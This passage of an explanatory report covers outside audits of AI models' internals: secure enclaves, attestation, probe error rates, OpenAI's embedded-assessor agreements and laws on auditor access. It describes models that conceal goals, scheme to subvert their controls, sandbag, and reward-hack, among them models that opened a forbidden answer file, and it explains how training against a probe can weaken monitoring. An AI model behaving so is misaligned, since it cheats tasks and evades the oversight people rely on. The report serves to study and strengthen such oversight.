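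A valid report proves only that the enclave started with certain software, not that the software is any good. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote login, so an administrator can change the program after the chip has signed its report. Gloria Z points out that a program can also send all its data to another server without breaking any of the hardware's protections. And if an auditor's code reads layer 30 when the probe was trained on layer 40, the chip will still sign the useless scores.

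*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends attestation from the audit to the public service. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the tests and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, test code, test data and result. A public log stores the statement. A second enclave later serves the model to users. It starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log, and it signs each answer together with the audit result. Users can then check that an answer came from the audited model, which random checks can establish only statistically.

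The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on CPUs because the enclaves it used did not support GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of 12 cents. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU version could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

The researchers also had to compress the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit it into memory. They suggest that a provider could audit the compressed copy and then deploy the original, because an enclave can attest that the copy came from the original. This may be acceptable for an audit that tests the model's answers, although the copy scored 51.4% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the less compressed version on the GPU. The compressed copy would be a poor basis for an internal audit, because it computes different activations from the original.

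Every party also has to trust the hardware vendor. Running the audit on several vendors' chips would let each party choose which vendor's signature to trust, but a flaw in any one vendor's chips could leak the model.

A state is unlikely to accept a signature from a chip made by its rival. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a scheme that doesn't need a chip both states trust. Devices on the network cables of a data centre hash the traffic to and from its AI servers. The inspecting state receives only the signed hashes, while the other state keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, and the data centre's owner has to bring the matching data to a room with no outside connection. Computers there rerun the work, and only an answer in an agreed format leaves the room. Each side repeats the critical steps on its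 own devices and compares the results.

Two models can produce the same text through different computations, so Cankaya suggests also recording hashes or numerical summaries of the activations. Summaries would probably be more practical, since a tiny rounding difference changes a hash completely.

Cankaya expects the scheme to deter cheating if the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain. This works only if both sides agree on what counts as detection, since a mismatch could result from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Deterrence weakens if the cheater can always blame a malfunction. Treating every fault as a violation would make the agreement collapse. The two states would therefore need to agree in advance on a procedure for disclosing progressively more information until they find the cause. The proposal is a working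 draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find its mistakes.

### Can the auditor look inside without taking the model?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that enclaves disable debugging tools, since anyone able to trace a program could read its secrets. An internal audit is a kind of tracing, so the auditor can't attach tools from outside, and the software inside the enclave has to include them from the start. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left interpretability research out of their design.

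Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, made an early case for secure outside audits of this kind. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has since developed a detailed design, which it presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*. The design has three main parts:

- Enclaves hold the model, so the auditor never has a copy.
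- A fixed interface offers a set list of operations. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, these are capturing activations, steering, analysing which experts a model uses, and computing gradients with respect to the input.
- A controlled exit restricts and monitors the data that the auditor takes away.

The amount of data an auditor can export from the enclave needs a limit because the auditor could hide weights among the results. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB, and the auditor may export 10 MB. Even if the entire export were stolen weights, the auditor would get only 1/14,000 of the model. But 10 MB can also hold the activations for only about 600 tokens from one of the model's 80 layers. The auditor would therefore have to run the probes inside the enclave and export their scores. With one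 2-byte score per token, 10 MB would cover five million tokens.

A fixed interface also limits what the auditor can discover. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model, so the auditor would have to train it inside the enclave, and the listed operations do not include training. They do not include searching the training data either, though all three winning teams in Anthropic's first blind audit relied on that data.

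Pour Demain tested part of the design on GLM-5.1, a large open model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H200 chips and vLLM-Lens, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for copying activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves, report that protection made the model 33 to 38% slower. In ordinary use, the slowdown is about 5 to 7%.

The extra delay comes from the traffic between the main processor and the GPU. The GPU computes at almost full speed inside an enclave, but the hardware has to encrypt every message between the two. Generating one token takes hundreds of separate operations. vLLM normally records the sequence once, and the processor can then start the whole recording with a single instruction. A recording contains only the GPU's operations and skips the hooks. vLLM-Lens therefore turns the recordings off, and the processor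 has to send each instruction separately through the encrypted connection. McCann-Sayles and Verma measured these effects one at a time, apparently on another model:

| Set-up | Time without protection | Time with protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Recordings off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Turning off the recordings accounts for most of the slowdown, and the hooks themselves add little. But these percentages understate the total slowdown, because they compare each set-up with hooks to the same set-up without them. A protected model with hooks took nearly five times as long as an ordinary one without them. That may be fast enough for an audit of a few thousand transcripts, but hardly for a service that monitors every conversation. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the recordings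 only for the layers that the auditor wants to read.

The trial showed that the tools can run in protected hardware, but it did not test whether a company would entrust a secret model to the system. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the protected hardware as ready for use but says developers still have to build and test the interface for auditors.

Google DeepMind has put a proprietary model into an enclave, but did not let anyone examine its internals. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the test in August. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts about harmful content. The evaluators could not see the weights, and OpenMined's *PySyft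 used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the prompts or the responses. OpenMined supplied the software and had tested the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset.

In principle, each side in such a test can also keep parts of its code secret. The software checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Gemini's code used Google's own functions as well as public ones, so the check could not cover all of it, and AVERI accepted this limitation.

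Enclaves are supposed to be safe as long as the cloud operator and the chip maker don't collude. Here Google both ran the cloud and owned the model, and the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from the model's owner. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and get the same hash. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that this requires more trust in the company.

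The test examined only answers, but secrecy for the auditor would be at least as useful in an internal audit. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without mutual privacy, people may trust neither the auditor's independence nor the results. A developer that obtained an auditor's probe could also train its next model to score low on it.

### Is the finding right?

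Attestation can prove that a certain probe gave a certain transcript a score of 0.97. How strongly that score indicates that the model lied depends on the probe's error rate, which the auditor has to measure on models whose faults are known.

These models should be new to the auditor, unlike those on which AuditBench refined its tools. An independent body could therefore keep a private set of models with planted faults and give auditors access to them through an enclave. The set would have to be fairly large, because an auditor who finds the fault in 16 of 20 models has a recall of 80% with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. The faults should also be planted in several ways, because the planting method had a large effect on success in AuditBench.

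Auditors also need sound models as controls. An auditor who accuses none of ten sound models might still have a false positive rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% requires about 60 sound models with no false accusations. Some controls should have odd but harmless habits, like those that misled the blue team in the sandbagging game. The controls should also include models closely related to the one under audit, because a probe's threshold can shift from one model to another.

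The auditor should publish both error rates, along with hashes of the code and the probe that produced them. Readers could then check that the auditor used the same tools on the real model. If the auditor changed the threshold after measuring the error rates, the hashes would differ and the published rates would no longer apply.

A second audit team can catch mistakes that error rates miss. It should receive the same committed model, choose its own tools, and not see the first team's conclusions. With Claude Mythos Preview, for example, a second measure of evaluation awareness gave readers a reason to doubt the first.

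Finally, the auditor needs detectors that the developer has not used in training. Training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, published by the company Goodfire in November, examined when this happens. Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

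total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

In one version, the penalty grows with the score of a probe for reward hacking (getting a good result by cheating). Booth describes one of the experiments in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file with the answers, which it told them not to open. After ordinary training, the models opened the file almost every time, but after training with the penalty they almost never did. Goodfire then trained both kinds of model on chess problems. Models trained without the earlier penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, while those trained with it did so less than 1% of the time.

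The penalty can change the weights so that the model is less likely to cheat, or so that the same cheating produces activations that the probe scores lower. Researchers can largely prevent the second effect by treating the score as a fixed number, so that training does not calculate how changing the activations would lower it. In the settings that Fel and colleagues tested, the original probe remained mostly reliable with this precaution but became much worse at detecting cheating without it, even though the model had largely stopped cheating.

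A weakened probe does not always mean that the information has gone. Fel and colleagues describe three possible changes:

- The concept moves to a different direction in the activations.
- It disappears from the layer that the probe reads.
- It remains in a form that no linear probe can detect, such as in how several numbers vary together.

In most settings, a new linear probe fitted to the trained model could recover the concept. Fitting the probe requires labelled examples from that model, and an auditor may have few examples of a behaviour that training has almost eliminated.

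In a test on harmful answers, training worked better when the probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model instead of those of the model being trained. The trained model gave fewer harmful answers than when the probe was continually updated, at the same level of usefulness, and was easier to monitor. Goodfire had reported a similar advantage earlier in 2026 in *Features as Rewards*, where it trained a model to invent fewer facts and could still use the probe to monitor it afterwards.

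The largest model in the November experiments had 32 billion parameters, which Booth puts at roughly 1/300th of the size of leading systems. Goodfire also rents interpretability tools to AI companies, so it has an interest in showing that such training is safe. For now, an auditor has good reason to ask a developer which detectors it used in training and to keep at least one detector secret from the developer. This safeguard is incomplete because a secret probe for reward hacking may rely on much the same direction as the developer's own, so training could weaken both.

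### One audit from commitment to publication

Suppose a developer hires an outside auditor to find out whether a new model conceals a goal. The auditor has already examined 20 unfamiliar planted-fault models and 60 sound ones, finding 16 of the faults and making no false accusations. The audit might go as follows:

| Step | Where trust remains |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and the operator's instructions. | The developer may have other versions that it never mentions. |
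| The auditor publishes a commitment to the questions, probe, threshold and code. | The developer's list of the detectors it used in training may be incomplete. |
| An enclave starts, and both sides check its signed report. | Both sides rely on the chip maker, and on any code they cannot inspect or rebuild. |
| Each side sends its files, and the enclave checks them against the commitments. | The cloud operator and the chip maker could collude. |
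| The enclave asks the model about possible goals, reads its activations and releases only the agreed results. | The questions may not bring out the fault. |
| A second auditor repeats the work with other tools. | Both may have the same blind spot. |
| The developer releases the model, and random checks compare it with the commitment. | A version that differs only on rare inputs may pass, and the checks do not cover models used inside the company. |
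| The auditor publishes the finding and its error rates. | A natural fault may be harder to find than a planted one. |

The developer could also repeat the audit until it gets a result it likes. In the double-blind design, whoever hosts the enclave can stop an audit that is going badly by switching the enclave off. The enclave should therefore record the start of each audit in a public log, before anyone knows the result. If the developer started four audits and only one ended in a report, readers could then see that the other three had been started.

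If the probe flags nothing, the auditor can report finding no faults in this model with a method that found 16 of 20 planted ones. If one model in ten conceals a goal, and the method has 80% recall and no false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability that this model conceals one from 10% to about 2%. If the true recall is only 56%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the probability is nearly 5%.

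## What outside auditors may see: agreements, laws and proposals

An outside auditor can examine a commercial model's activations only if the developer agrees or a law requires it to allow access. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both arranged for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Much of the argument since then has been about what these evaluators may look at and publish.

### OpenAI's four agreements

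OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first "embedded assessors". The commentator thezvi quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records |
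| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples from checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, supporting documents |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Internal models and systems |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. An auditor who can compare checkpoints may be able to find out when a behaviour first appeared.

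Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the central concern is subversion, which means that a model undermines the controls on itself or on its successors. The team will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
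- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Internal evidence would be most useful for the last claim, because a model may plan something it never writes down. OpenAI's description of Apollo's access mentions checkpoints and monitoring systems but not activations.

OpenAI chose the one training run that METR may examine, but METR may set its own priorities within it. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate study of OpenAI's monitors but have not yet settled what it will cover.

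Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an outside assessor's terms of access. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models for six weeks, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will see raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and some of OpenAI's safety cases, which OpenAI defines as structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. They can also run some of Transluce's own tools on the models. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any further access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

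Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. The two organizations plan a deeper follow-up assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

### The assessor that reads activations

Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI is the one centred on internal states. Goodfire's researchers will have access to internal signals during training and will look for known risks and odd behaviour that ordinary monitoring may miss, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*.

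Goodfire will have the best view of the activations of any assessor, but it will report mainly to OpenAI, whose researchers will use the findings to improve the models. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work as debugging and alignment, and thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but it is not an independent audit.

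Goodfire also has commercial ties to the companies it might audit. Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. IT之家, citing The Information, reports that a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February 2026 valuation. Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell to several developers.

The other three assessors may still learn a lot without activations. In Anthropic's first blind audit, every winning team found the planted fault through the training data. OpenAI has promised Apollo Research relevant training data. Activations would matter more for a fault that left no obvious trace in the data or the written reasoning.

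### Who decides what auditors may publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from the company's older contracts, which required outside testers to submit every publication for OpenAI's written approval. The excerpts define confidential information to include any unreleased model, the model's outputs and anything a tester creates or discovers by using the model.

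Under such a clause, an auditor who trained a probe on an unreleased model would need OpenAI's permission to publish the probe's error rates. The clause covers only models that are unreleased at the time of publication, so the restriction on outputs would ease once the model was public. A finding about a model that OpenAI never released could stay secret for much longer.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of these people said Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed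 by 8 October.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the relationship develops. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators can disclose that it made major redactions.

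The November agreements are closer to the pledges than the 2025 contracts were, but they contain important restrictions. Apollo Research's terms, as thezvi quotes them, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

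Transluce has editorial control of its report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The publishing restriction could hide serious problems from the public. For example, an unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents in the July incident at Hugging Face, and Transluce could not publish test results on a model like that.

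### Employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Critics argue that the November agreements do not provide it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought that only two of them could really talk to employees. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

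Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they may speak to. It adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses, but Transluce's own announcement supports part of the criticism, describing the access as not comparable to an employee's.

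thezvi reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also object to the agreements, which they consider a retreat from Altman's promise. They believe the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants hidden. OpenAI had accused them of improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they might make other employees more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

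Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. thezvi considers the four assessors credible and welcomes the work as a first step, but thinks it does not fulfil the promise.

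Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the evaluators will have employee-like access, but that Accenture has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. The two firms' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. According to Reuters, Anthropic said when it named Faculty in September that it was still working out what the evaluators could see and how they would report. Employee-like access would be broader than anything in OpenAI's agreements, but its value to the public will depend on those details.

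Non-profit evaluators also have conflicts of interest. METR disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because it uses their products for free and works with unreleased models. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at these companies. NPR describes the field as a few dozen organisations worldwide, so people with the right expertise will often know the people they audit.

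### European rules on access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power that no private auditor has. The Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the provider's documents do not settle whether the provider complies with the law, or if the Commission needs to investigate systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can request access through a programming interface or other suitable technical means, including access to source code.

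Article 92 does not mention activations, but "other technical means" could include software that reads them. The Commission can therefore ask for internal access, though the Act does not guarantee any particular kind. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

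The power helps only if the necessary records exist, and the Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to store activations. Separate rules require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep automatic logs of events in the system's operation. National authorities can request these logs, but could not recompute the model's activations for a rejected applicant from the logs alone.

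The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific about internal states. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act. In the appendices to its safety and security chapter, companies that sign the code agree to give evaluation teams adequate access to their models. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients and logits (the model's scores for possible next tokens).

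The code uses the words "where appropriate" but, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, it does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. A developer might decide that queries are enough to test a model's knowledge of biology. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging might want activations as well, but the code does not give the evaluator the right to decide.

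The appendix also covers a developer's own evaluation teams, so a company could give its staff full internal access and outsiders less. Only signatories commit to using independent external evaluators as well, except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when no qualified evaluator is available.

### American laws, bills and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a model, they must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so. The law does not give evaluators access to activations or weights.

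SB 53 covers some of the behaviour that internal audits are meant to find. A developer must notify the state if, outside a test designed to provoke this, a model uses deception to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. However, the developer does not have to search the model's activations for such deception. The developer may also remove trade secrets from published documents if it justifies the redactions and keeps the full versions for five years.

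New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. An incident report might prompt questions about a model's internal states, but the law does not give outside auditors the right to examine them.

Two California bills deal with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would give the developer some protection against lawsuits over harm. Each organisation would propose its own auditing method, so it could choose whether to require internal access. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct. The register could help customers avoid unqualified auditors, but it would not give auditors access to developers' systems.

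President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Reuters notes that the one-page document does not explain how the reviews should work. OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, but a company could also keep the pledge by hiring an auditor who only sends questions to the model.

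| Measure | Force | Access to internal states | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Permits the Commission to request it | Requires event logs for high-risk systems |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Calls for it where appropriate | No duty to store activations |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Ignores it | Requires developers to keep unredacted documents |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Ignores it | Requires incident reports |
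| California SB 813 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Leaves it to each certifying organisation | Leaves them to each certifying organisation |
| California AB 1405 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Ignores it | No duty to store activations |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Ignores it | Ignores them |

Lawsuits are another way to obtain a developer's records. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In American civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant records from the other. These might include transcripts and any stored activations, though a court may keep them confidential. Lawsuits also usually begin only after the harm has happened.

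### Proposals for measuring access and assurance

Because contracts and laws use phrases such as "deep access" and "appropriate access", readers cannot easily compare one audit with another. Charnock and colleagues propose describing access separately from the information an evaluator receives and the time available. They define three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
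|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

Transluce's pilot seems closest to AL2, since its staff will see raw chains of thought and internal documents but have not announced any access to weights or activations. Goodfire's access to the model may be closer to AL3. However, the levels do not measure independence, and Transluce's arrangement is more independent than Goodfire's.

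Time can limit an audit as much as access does. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for five business days before its release and got four, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Audits of internal states could take even longer, because probes and activation oracles usually have to be trained or calibrated for each new model. Transluce has six weeks, or about 30 working days minus any holidays, but it has to review a whole set of alignment tests.

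Researchers have also proposed AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much an audit can establish. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. An auditor with AL3 access could still provide little assurance if the developer chose which model to show. To reach the higher assurance levels, an auditor would therefore need both access to the model's internals and proof that the audited model is the deployed one.

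Apollo Research proposes extending audits to training, with third parties routinely examining checkpoints, the tasks used in reinforcement learning, the rewards and the developer's response to warning signs. It argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming, the covert pursuit of hidden goals. A model that has learned to behave well whenever it detects a test might have shown clearer signs of scheming at an earlier checkpoint.

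METR's October proposal on evaluators' working conditions, as quoted by Mother Jones, recommended giving them access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee who studies similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. This access would be especially useful for audits of a model's internal states, because an auditor with the training code could train a copy of the model with a planted fault and test whether the auditing tools detect it.

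More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September 2026 that set out minimum conditions for evaluators. The conditions Reuters lists are broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. These support each other, because an evaluator with complete access may still hesitate to publish findings for fear of losing that access.

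Amodei had taken a more cautious position on legislation in an April 2025 essay. He argued that people needed to understand AI models' internal workings before the models became overwhelmingly powerful, and urged companies and governments to put more effort into interpretability. But he thought the methods were too undeveloped for a law to prescribe particular tests. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model, so that the public could compare them.

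This kind of disclosure would show which companies examine activations, but it would not let outsiders check the results. A company could describe its methods accurately and still miss a fault.

### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Developers worry that auditors will take what they learn to a competitor. According to Reuters, they have discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Such a ban would reduce leaks, but because the field has only a few dozen organisations, it could also leave some developers without a qualified auditor.

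A trade secret may be the information needed to judge a risk. If an auditor found that a particular reward in training had taught a model to hide its mistakes, readers would want to know what the reward was so they could assess the finding. But the developer might regard its reward design as one of its most valuable secrets.

A partial answer is to let auditors see more than they may publish. The auditor could report publicly that it found the cause and confirmed it by removing the reward, and give the full details to an oversight body. Transluce's agreement works somewhat like this, but its complete report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A public authority would be more independent. The EU's AI Act already obliges the Commission and its experts to protect confidential information, so evaluations under the Act could follow this model.

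*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argues that evaluators also have secrets to protect. If an auditor has to work on the developer's computers while its staff watch, the developer may learn which probe the auditor uses.

Theft of the weights is a more serious danger for the developer, because a thief could run the model without safeguards. But an auditor can read activations without having a copy of the weights. OpenAI's assessors will work on site, and protected hardware could give others remote access to a fixed set of operations. Some risk remains under these measures, because each additional person or tool with access is another way the weights could be stolen. Still, they give developers less reason to refuse all internal access, though a developer could reasonably refuse to hand over a copy of the model.

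### Whether the methods are ready

Some people doubt that auditors should examine internal states while the tools still make so many mistakes, and the experiments with planted faults give them good reason. A company required to pass a lie-detection test might have to withdraw a sound model because of a false alarm, or might release a faulty one because the probe missed a lie.

Behavioural tests have similar problems. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively, and that evaluating groups of agents is "a mess". Excluding auditors because their methods are immature would also mean excluding most current testing.

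Interpretability may also be improving faster than the critics expect. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that individual neurons in large language models are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate that roughly 90% of the neuron "poles" (roughly, the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job.

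Some OpenAI employees called the result a historic breakthrough, while interpretability researchers tended to be more restrained. thezvi considers it an important advance but does not expect it to solve interpretability soon. Knowing what each neuron mainly does would help an auditor choose where to look, but the auditor would still have to work out how thousands of neurons together produced a particular answer, and whether that answer was a lie.

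The tools are immature, which is a strong reason not to require a clean scan by law before a model is released, but a weaker reason to stop auditors from trying the tools and publishing their error rates. Researchers have measured these rates mostly on open models and on planted faults, and outside access to commercial models would show whether the results hold there too. A law could also guarantee access without naming a method, so that auditors could change tools as the research progressed.

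### False reassurance

An audit can make people too confident in a model if they remember that experts examined it but overlook how little those experts could examine. The work of OpenAI's four assessors could leave large gaps. thezvi notes that none of the four projects is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. METR's first assessment covers one training run, and Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses, so neither is an audit of every model in use.

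OpenAI's guidance for assessors is broader than these first projects. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants several assessors to check different parts of its safety cases, from training to public release. They would ask whether the evidence supports each claim and whether staff followed the stated conditions. The guidance would address some of the gaps if OpenAI applied it in full. It also gives developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, which can protect users from attackers but delays warning the public.

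Auditors can limit false reassurance by publishing the conditions of their work. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain what it could not assess, and Transluce will list the requests OpenAI turned down. If OpenAI refused an auditor's request for activations, readers would know that a report of no hidden goals rested on other evidence. Without such a record, they might assume the auditor had examined the model's internal states and found nothing.

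Disclosure cannot remove the pressure on evaluators to please developers. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings after investigating the Hugging Face incident, and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they told readers that they had drafted, edited and redacted the report under the influence of a concern that they might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, according to Reuters. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they should be, so that evaluators would not depend on a developer's goodwill for future access.
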